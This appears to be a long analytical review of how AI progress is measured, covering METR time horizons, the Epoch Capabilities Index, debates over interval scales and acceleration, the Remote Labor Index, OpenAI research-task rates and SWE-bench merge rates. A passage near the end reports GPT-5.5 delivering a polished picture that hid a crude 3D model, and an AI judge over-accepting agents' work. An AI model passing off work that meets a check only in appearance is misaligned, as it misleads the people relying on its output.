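In its original 2025 study, METR combined three sets of tasks to cover models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The easiest set had 66 short steps from software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest was RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

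People attempted the tasks for pay, with bonuses for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counted as a two-hour task. Twelve models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit and a generous token allowance.

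For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The curve has the same form as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

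Take an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs, which may be only a few minutes for a four-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person could do in four hours, because the tasks are mostly software work.

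Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, thinks the 50% threshold is too low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability is the main weakness of these systems and that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it. His objection is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can be trusted with 16-hour jobs. It matters less for the growth rate. As long as β stays the same, the invented model's 80% horizon will be a quarter of its 50% horizon, and both will double at the same pace. But a commenter in the discussion of *METR Time Horizons* said that the two horizons had moved in lockstep but had begun to diverge. If that continues, forecasters will have to specify the threshold even when they quote only a doubling time.

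Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the small, unrepresentative sample of people who set the human times, as well as the tasks. A computer scores every task in the original study, no task involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR had acknowledged many of the differences between its tasks and real work. These differences are strong reasons to doubt that a model with a four-hour horizon could replace four hours of an employee's work, but they don't show that the measured improvement is false.

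Uncertainty in the human times affects horizons much more than growth rates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for this uncertainty. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, because people who fail would usually have needed longer than those who succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. For example, if every task takes twice as long as METR thought, every horizon doubles but the slope of the trend stays the same.

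The measured growth rate could still be too low if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, because METR would then underestimate the length of those tasks and therefore the horizons of the newest models. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Doubling times and harder tasks

Horizons have grown from seconds to more than a day of work. The values below come from different versions of METR's task set, so small differences between them mean little:

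| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Most of these figures appear in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher.

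METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted then that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. METR later revised the task set and added newer models, and *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or growth of more than 10-fold a year.

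By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability, and its 12-hour horizon has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of about 16 hours, nearly exhausted the task set at the 50% threshold. The time-horizon measure had avoided saturation by combining tests of different difficulty, but it still depended on people writing harder ones.

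METR published results on a new set of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10-fold growth a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, going from 50 minutes in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes about five doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is reasonably close to 3.6 months, given that the two horizons come from different tasks.

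The November figure therefore doesn't show another acceleration. The pace is almost the same as in the previous estimate for recent models, and the big change is relative to the seven-month trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, gives four months for the earlier plot. That presumably refers to a later version than METR's first, which had a headline figure of seven months.

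The new set has longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can therefore have a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks and still fail a much shorter task that requires taste. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap, because developers can apply it most easily where a computer can check the answer.

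The horizon and the benchmark index mostly agree about which models are better. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability scores into horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

It accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to about three hours and GPT-4's 1.60 to about four minutes, which match METR's values. The frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year means that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four. Applying that growth to GPT-5's three hours gives about 38 hours for November 2026, compared with the 27 hours that METR found. That is a good result for a forecast over 15 months, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because developers who train heavily on checkable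 tasks will raise both measures together.

### What registers on each scale

The definition of innovation as capability ignores causes, but the scales don't all register the same causes:

| Change | Pretraining loss | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute in pretraining | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| More compute for each answer | No | If the benchmark allows it | If the token limit allows it |
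| A new tool around an old model | No | If the testers use it | If the testers use it |
| A cheaper model of equal skill | No | No | No |

The effect of reinforcement learning is large enough to reverse rankings. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures:

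| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models by loss but only third by capability score. The models rank in the same order on Ho and colleagues' scores as on Anthropic's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. That gain barely shows up in loss. Loss is still useful for forecasting how capable a model will be right after pretraining, as Kaplan says.

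Tools are harder to classify because testers never measure a model entirely by itself. They run it inside software that gives it the task and may let it search files or execute code. Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement in horizons came from such additions, including code interpreters and automatic checks. If so, the frontier still rose, since people can use the model and software together. But it would help in forecasting the next model to know how much of the gain came from the software. METR's *Notes* describe measurements of horizons with two such programs, Claude Code and Codex. Testing one model in several programs would separate the software's effect from the model's. The ECI can't easily separate them, because some of its scores come from outside sources that tested models in different ways.

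Allowing a model more compute for each answer can also improve its recorded results without any change to its weights. Ho and colleagues list some models with the amount of reasoning they were allowed, such as Claude Opus 4 with up to 16,000 tokens of thinking. The rules of a test can limit the benefit of extra compute. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the only measure without a speed-up was a test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools.

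The discussion of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how fast time horizons double with how fast the cost of running the models doubles. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months and the cost of each task doubles every two months. After a year, horizons will have grown 10-fold and costs 64-fold, so each hour of human work that the model can match will cost over six times as much. The capability would be real, but fewer people could afford it and the trend could not continue for long. If costs grow no faster than horizons, spending does not limit the trend.

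A cheaper model that only matches the capability of existing ones doesn't advance the frontier on any of these scales. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini scored 1.66 on Ho and colleagues' scale, almost the same as the much larger Claude 3 Opus at 1.67. It made that level of ability available to many more users, but it didn't raise the top score because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 1.81.

METR has proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that reflects the price of running an AI agent. As The Decoder describes it, this is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. These estimates are very uncertain. If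 the price of running an agent fell by half, its expenditure horizon would generally rise, while its ECI score and time horizon would stay the same.

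## Whether equal steps on a capability scale are equal amounts of progress

GPT-5 beats GPT-4 on both the ECI and the time horizon, but forecasters usually also want to know whether one step was bigger than the last and whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI encourages such comparisons in its guide to the ECI, which describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that we have no good reason to believe that any measure of AI capability is linear in this sense.

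### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. Someone without a thermometer can sort three bowls of water into cold, warm and hot, but can't say which of the two temperature gaps is bigger.

On an interval scale, a one-unit step is the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. But its zero is only the freezing point of water, so 30°C is not three times as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and on it 10°C and 30°C are 283 and 303, about 7% apart. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) traces these terms to a 1946 taxonomy by Stevens.

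Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but keeps equal steps equal. A monotonic transformation only has to keep the order. Squaring 10, 20 and 30 gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the order but turns two equal steps of 10 into steps of 300 and 500. If we know only the order, we can't say which spacing is right.

The same thing can happen with AI models. Take four invented models, released a year apart, that follow the time-horizon formula with a β of 0.7:

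| Year | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 64 hours | 6 | 98.5% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, is steady when measured in doublings, and slows when measured in success rate, where the yearly gains are about 30, 14 and 4 points. All three columns rank the models in the same order.

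*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this problem "measure-dependence" and gives chess as an example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The rating of the chess program Stockfish has risen steadily, by about 50 points a year, but its odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, by about a third each year.

### The argument

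Lewis's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Claims about how fast AI is improving, or whether it is accelerating, compare the sizes of steps. They therefore need an interval scale of capability.
2. Present measures track something related to capability, but we don't know how to convert one into the other. We can assume only that a higher score usually means a more capable model.
3. A conversion that keeps the order can still stretch or shrink any step.
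4. Claims about speed and acceleration therefore rest partly on a convention, namely the choice of scale.

The third premise is mathematical. In support of the second, Lewis points out that we already treat human test scores this way. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. A test can rank people correctly even if it is only a rough guide to mathematical ability, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires an almost exact relationship between scores and ability.

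The first premise is a little too broad. Suppose one developer's models go from 130 to 140 on the ECI in eight months and another's take 14 months. The first developer was faster over that stretch on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, because the comparison uses only the dates on which models crossed two fixed levels. Estimates of how far followers lag behind leaders also hold on any such scale, for the same reason. But the frontier crosses each stretch only once, so anyone who says it has accelerated is comparing two different stretches, and the premise does apply to that comparison.

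### One release measured in minutes and in doublings

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later.

| Unit | All progress up to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings | 13 since GPT-2 | 1.3 |

One version update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5 if progress is measured in minutes, but about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 if it is measured in doublings. Lewis finds the first result absurd. That result doesn't depend on these two models, because any quantity that doubles every six months grows by more than its entire starting value over seven months.

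The figures are uncertain. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 431 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 stayed at 293 minutes, the step between the two models would shrink to 138 minutes, or about half a doubling. Fitting other reasonable curves to the success rate changes the Opus 4.6 figure by a factor of about 1.5. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis.

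A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *General capability* recommends taking the logarithm and counting doublings instead of measuring capability in minutes. Lewis replies that a logarithm makes the graph easier to read but doesn't establish that capability is proportional to the logarithm.

Lewis does offer a reason why it might be closer. The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. Completion times in psychological studies tend to vary by multiples, and METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If this is right, steady gains in ability will produce exponentially growing time horizons because of how human completion times rise with difficulty. METR's data fit this account, since a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks it completes. Lewis concludes that the fairly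 straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of time horizons show essentially the same progress on two different vertical scales.

Even doublings may not be equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR had fitted a straight line between the logarithm of human time and a task's difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead, which better predicted held-back results. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

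Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their curve suggests that counting doublings overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024, when the leading models' horizons grew from about 4 minutes to about 40. If so, comparing later years with that period by counting doublings would underestimate any acceleration. However, their difficulty scale has its own conventions, since it also relies on a logistic formula.

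A forecast can depend heavily on how hard each doubling is compared with the last. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), gives the example of the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding. Changing the model's setting for the difficulty of successive doublings can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing that setting.

### How the link function sets the intervals of the ECI

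The ECI formula relates scores to capability through a logistic curve, which statisticians call a link function. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% corresponds to one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%.

If the link between capability and score were a straight line, equal gains in score would mean equal gains in capability. The first rise, of 23 points, would then be a capability gain about one and a half times as large as the second, of 15 points. The models would stay in the same order. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites a general version of this result from 1975, which is that any monotonic transformation of the fitted ability scores gives an equally valid model, provided the link function changes to match.

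Data can sometimes favour one link over another. Chess ratings moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted, as a footnote to *General capability* explains. Benchmark results are too sparse and noisy to settle the choice in this way. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and each accounted for between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

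Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, these anchors set the zero and the size of the unit, but they can't establish whether the step from 130 to 140 represents as much progress as the step from 140 to 150. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model with better-founded error bars but kept the logistic link, so the error bars cover uncertainty about a model's position on the scale but not about the scale itself.

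Lewis regards the choice between common link functions as a minor problem, because it hardly changes the broad picture. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank, which discards all information about intervals, gives numbers that still correlate with the ECI at about 0.97. But two scales can correlate almost perfectly even when one shows steady progress and the other shows its speed doubling, since a straight line correlates at about 0.99 with a line whose slope doubles halfway along.

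The more serious problem is that the ECI assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. The formula can shift the curve to match a benchmark's difficulty and stretch it to match its slope, but can't otherwise change it. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all share this shape. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

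An analyst could instead use only tests with equal slopes. One unit of ability would then raise the log odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, so the scale would be a true interval one. But it would measure success on those questions, and how that converts to general capability would still be unknown.

### How new tests can bend a trend

Benchmark designers write tests that can distinguish between current models, and Epoch AI prefers tests that models haven't yet saturated. The tests therefore change along with the models, which could change the shape of the measured trend.

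An index can rise faster simply because the mix of skills it tests has changed. Suppose models gain 2 points a year in writing and 6 points a year in programming, and an index averages one test of each. The index rises by 4 points a year. If researchers then add two more programming tests, it rises by 5 points a year, although models are improving no faster at either skill. The ECI is not a simple average, but Lewis thinks something similar may have happened to it. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, around the time developers began to release reasoning models, which are especially good at such tests.

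Equal improvements can also look unequal if the tests change in how sharply they discriminate between models. Epoch AI rates WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. An analyst who treated the two as equally sharp would count the same real improvement as 2.7 times as large on ARC-AGI.

The ECI avoids this crude mistake by estimating a slope for each test. But it estimates the slopes and the models' capabilities together, using incomplete data and the assumption about shape. If newer tests are sharper and the formula doesn't fully account for it, some of that sharpness will appear as faster progress by the models.

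Lewis suspects a similar break between METR's short and long tasks. The shortest quarter are single steps of software work, and most of the rest are longer jobs with many steps. Small differences in reliability per step have a larger effect on long jobs. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job 36% of the time, while one with 97% reliability completes it 54% of the time. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up once models have mastered the short ones. The leading models' scores do start to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

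This would also explain an odd result in Barry's note for METR. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits one slope for each model to all the tasks, and a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallow. Without them, the curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. That a model's horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks shows a problem with the shape of the fitted curve.

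A simpler source of error at the top of the range is that most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated lengths, because nobody completed them under timed conditions. According to Kwa, Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, if METR overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks twofold, a real rise from 1 hour to 8 hours (three doublings) would appear as a rise from 1 hour to 16 hours (four doublings). Recent progress would look a third faster than it was, while the total number of doublings since GPT-2 would change by less than a tenth.

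### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that combines several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each set of results. They included a single straight line, a line with one bend, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that steepen continuously, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve will almost always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. It mainly compared the curves' average error over the following six months.

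Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. For those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. For the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

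Epoch AI guarded against some of the problems above by repeating the analysis with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions held. But on individual measures, several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

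Using a logarithmic scale is also a convention. Epoch AI counts a constant doubling time as steady progress, so "acceleration" here means that the doubling time got shorter. If time horizons were measured in minutes rather than on a log scale, every year of exponential growth would count as acceleration. The size of the speed-up also depends on the scale. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024, but only a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024.

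### Telling real acceleration from sharper tests

Lewis's rival explanation covers the same four results. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones on average, or about twice as steep without a penalty that pulls the estimates together. The mathematics index also changes from shallower to steeper tests, because it combines one older test with several newer ones. WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so it has no such change and should show no bend.

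Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. The newer tests might really be sharper, and the formula might account for that correctly. Or the older tests might only seem less sharp because most models in the data score near the top of them.

Better evidence could separate the two explanations:

- Researchers could run many models from before and after 2024 on one test with a wide range. A real acceleration should show up within the test, while a bend caused by joining tests together should disappear.
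- Epoch AI could recalculate the ECI using, for each model, only benchmarks that existed before its release. If the bend survived, tests written with the new models in mind couldn't have caused it.
- Developers that were slower to adopt reasoning training would provide a natural comparison. If the scale is at fault, their trends should bend when their models reach a certain score, even before they change their methods. If reasoning training is the cause, the bend should come when they adopt it, whatever their score at the time.

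More statistical analysis of the existing data may not settle the question. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether recent models have improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. In METR's data, a formula with a single rising ability and equally sharp tasks reproduced most of the apparent shift towards hard tasks. When sharpness was also allowed to vary, the estimated extra gain on hard tasks could be positive or negative depending on the starting values used to fit the formula.

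They got a clearer answer from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems that people had already sorted by difficulty. They estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked the results on the hard ones. Under their most cautious assumption, models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with about 18% predicted from the easier ones. This doesn't directly measure the pace of progress, but it gives some support to Lewis's account, because an index that adds hard programming tests will favour newer models more than their results on easier problems would justify.

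Some of the acceleration is probably real, because developers changed their training methods in 2024 and the new models were much better at mathematics and programming. "Two to three times" fairly describes the slopes on Epoch AI's scales, but forecasters shouldn't treat it as a measurement of how much faster capability in general improved.

### Replies to the argument

Some critics think Lewis underrates how well the scales agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores convert fairly well into time horizons, and when Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If one scale is close to a straight-line function of the other, they agree about the sizes of steps as well as the order. Similarly, mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, but early thermometers using them agreed well enough for scientists to improve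 both kinds before there was a theory of temperature.

This agreement is evidence that the intervals aren't arbitrary, but it would be stronger evidence if the measures had less in common. Both use a logistic curve, and both moved to harder, multi-step tasks as reasoning models arrived, so they could be distorted in the same way. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon, because the ECI draws on more varied data. That is plausible, but it assumes that whether progress is linear doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it.

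Agreement among AI models may also not extend to people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can reproduce both orderings, so even whether people rank above or below these models depends on which tests go into the index.

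Another reply is that a break in a trend can be informative without true units. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. If progress on a fixed scale suddenly changes pace, either something happened to the models or the scale itself has a corner at that level. Lewis then has to point to a particular seam in the scale, as the essay does. But the data don't clearly show a corner. Smoothly steepening curves predicted the scores nearly as well as trends with a corner, and the bend in the ECI that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning models.

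Finally, a forecaster can predict the score itself. "Will any model reach 180 on the ECI by the end of 2027?" has a clear answer whether or not the steps are equal, and Epoch AI tested this kind of prediction in its cross-validation. The question should name a version of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in and may change the anchors. The choice of scale still affects which trends look simple enough to extend, but a bad choice will lead to bad predictions, which forecasters can learn from. Kwa takes a similar view of time horizons and considers the long-run slope more important than any single model's value.

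Predicting a score is less useful to someone who cares about a different outcome. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same forum, recommends tracking particular milestones or comparing sample outputs from two models. Otherwise the forecaster has to convert the score into that outcome, and unequal steps become a problem again. For example, Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and if each failure takes a person twice as long to fix, the person saves no time.

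## Innovation as useful work and economic value

Someone forecasting jobs or economic growth can measure those outcomes directly instead of estimating them from test scores. In this sense, innovation in AI is any change that lets people use AI for work it couldn't do before, or get the same work done for less, so a higher test score alone doesn't count.

People often conflate four measures of useful work and economic value: how often AI succeeds at real work, the price of a fixed level of performance, the revenue of AI companies, and productivity across the economy. Suppose a model learns to draw floor plans for which a professional charges $400, and its developer charges $20 each. The success rate rises immediately. The developer's revenue grows by $20 per plan, while the customer saves $380. National productivity hardly changes until many customers switch. A series of AI prices shows no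 fall, because there is no earlier AI price for floor plans to compare with.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do jobs that clients have paid for. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

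Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. According to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, the record was 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 held it. Those rates equal about 6, 38 and 99 of the 240 projects.

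The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, describes this as a doubling every three months. The arithmetic is right, but the trend can't last, because one more doubling gives 83% and the next would pass 100%. The early scores probably understated how fast agents were improving. When Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare agents with each other, newer models did steadily better even though almost all of their work was unacceptable. Work that improves from very poor to nearly acceptable still fails, so the automation rate can stay low and then jump when many projects become acceptable at about the same time.

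Better models aren't the only cause of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for its July results, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that critiqued the work until it found no more problems or the budget ran out. This setup makes it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved, but that matters less for a measure of useful work, since paying customers could use the same setup.

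Cost matters more, because a client deciding whether to try AI first needs to know the cost of the failures as well as the success rate. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which set the July record. If every project had used the full $150, each accepted result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. Actual spending was lower, because the organizers chose a limit that most projects wouldn't reach.

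The index also gives equal weight to a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation. Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total dollar value because they were cheaper than average.

Human judges make the index slow to update, so the organizers tried an AI judge. They calibrated it on older models, for which people had accepted 3.3% of the work. On newer models it was far too generous:

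| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make and deliver an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Catching this requires opening the 3D file in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track which one leads, but a trend based on its scores would have risen much too fast.

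Even the human-judged figure of 41% covers only part of remote work. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need a team or conversation with the client. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capability index. Epoch AI is one small organization, but its work includes things that a freelance brief leaves out.

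### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often AI agents succeed at tasks given to them by the company's researchers. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds figures for broader groups of tasks, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

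The overall rate can therefore change because researchers delegate different tasks. Suppose agents' success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the requests to three-fifths, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents have not improved at either task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its increase may have this cause. The overall rate could also understate improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work. Publishing the rate for each kind of task every month would largely show how much of the change comes from better agents.

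OpenAI's earlier report of the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Those results call for some caution because the AI judge of freelance work was so generous. In the September data, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents finished alone, so a forecaster shouldn't join the two series.

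Completing a task is also different from having a new idea. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Agents could double their completion rate by taking over routine work without adding any new ideas.

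### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix reported problems in public software projects. An automated grader accepts a fix if the software then passes a set of tests. In real projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the official version.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two standards experimentally. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

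Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The average gap between the grader's score and the maintainers' was 24 percentage points. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

METR doesn't think this shows a basic limit on what the models could do. A human developer would normally get comments and revise the code, but the models had one attempt. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

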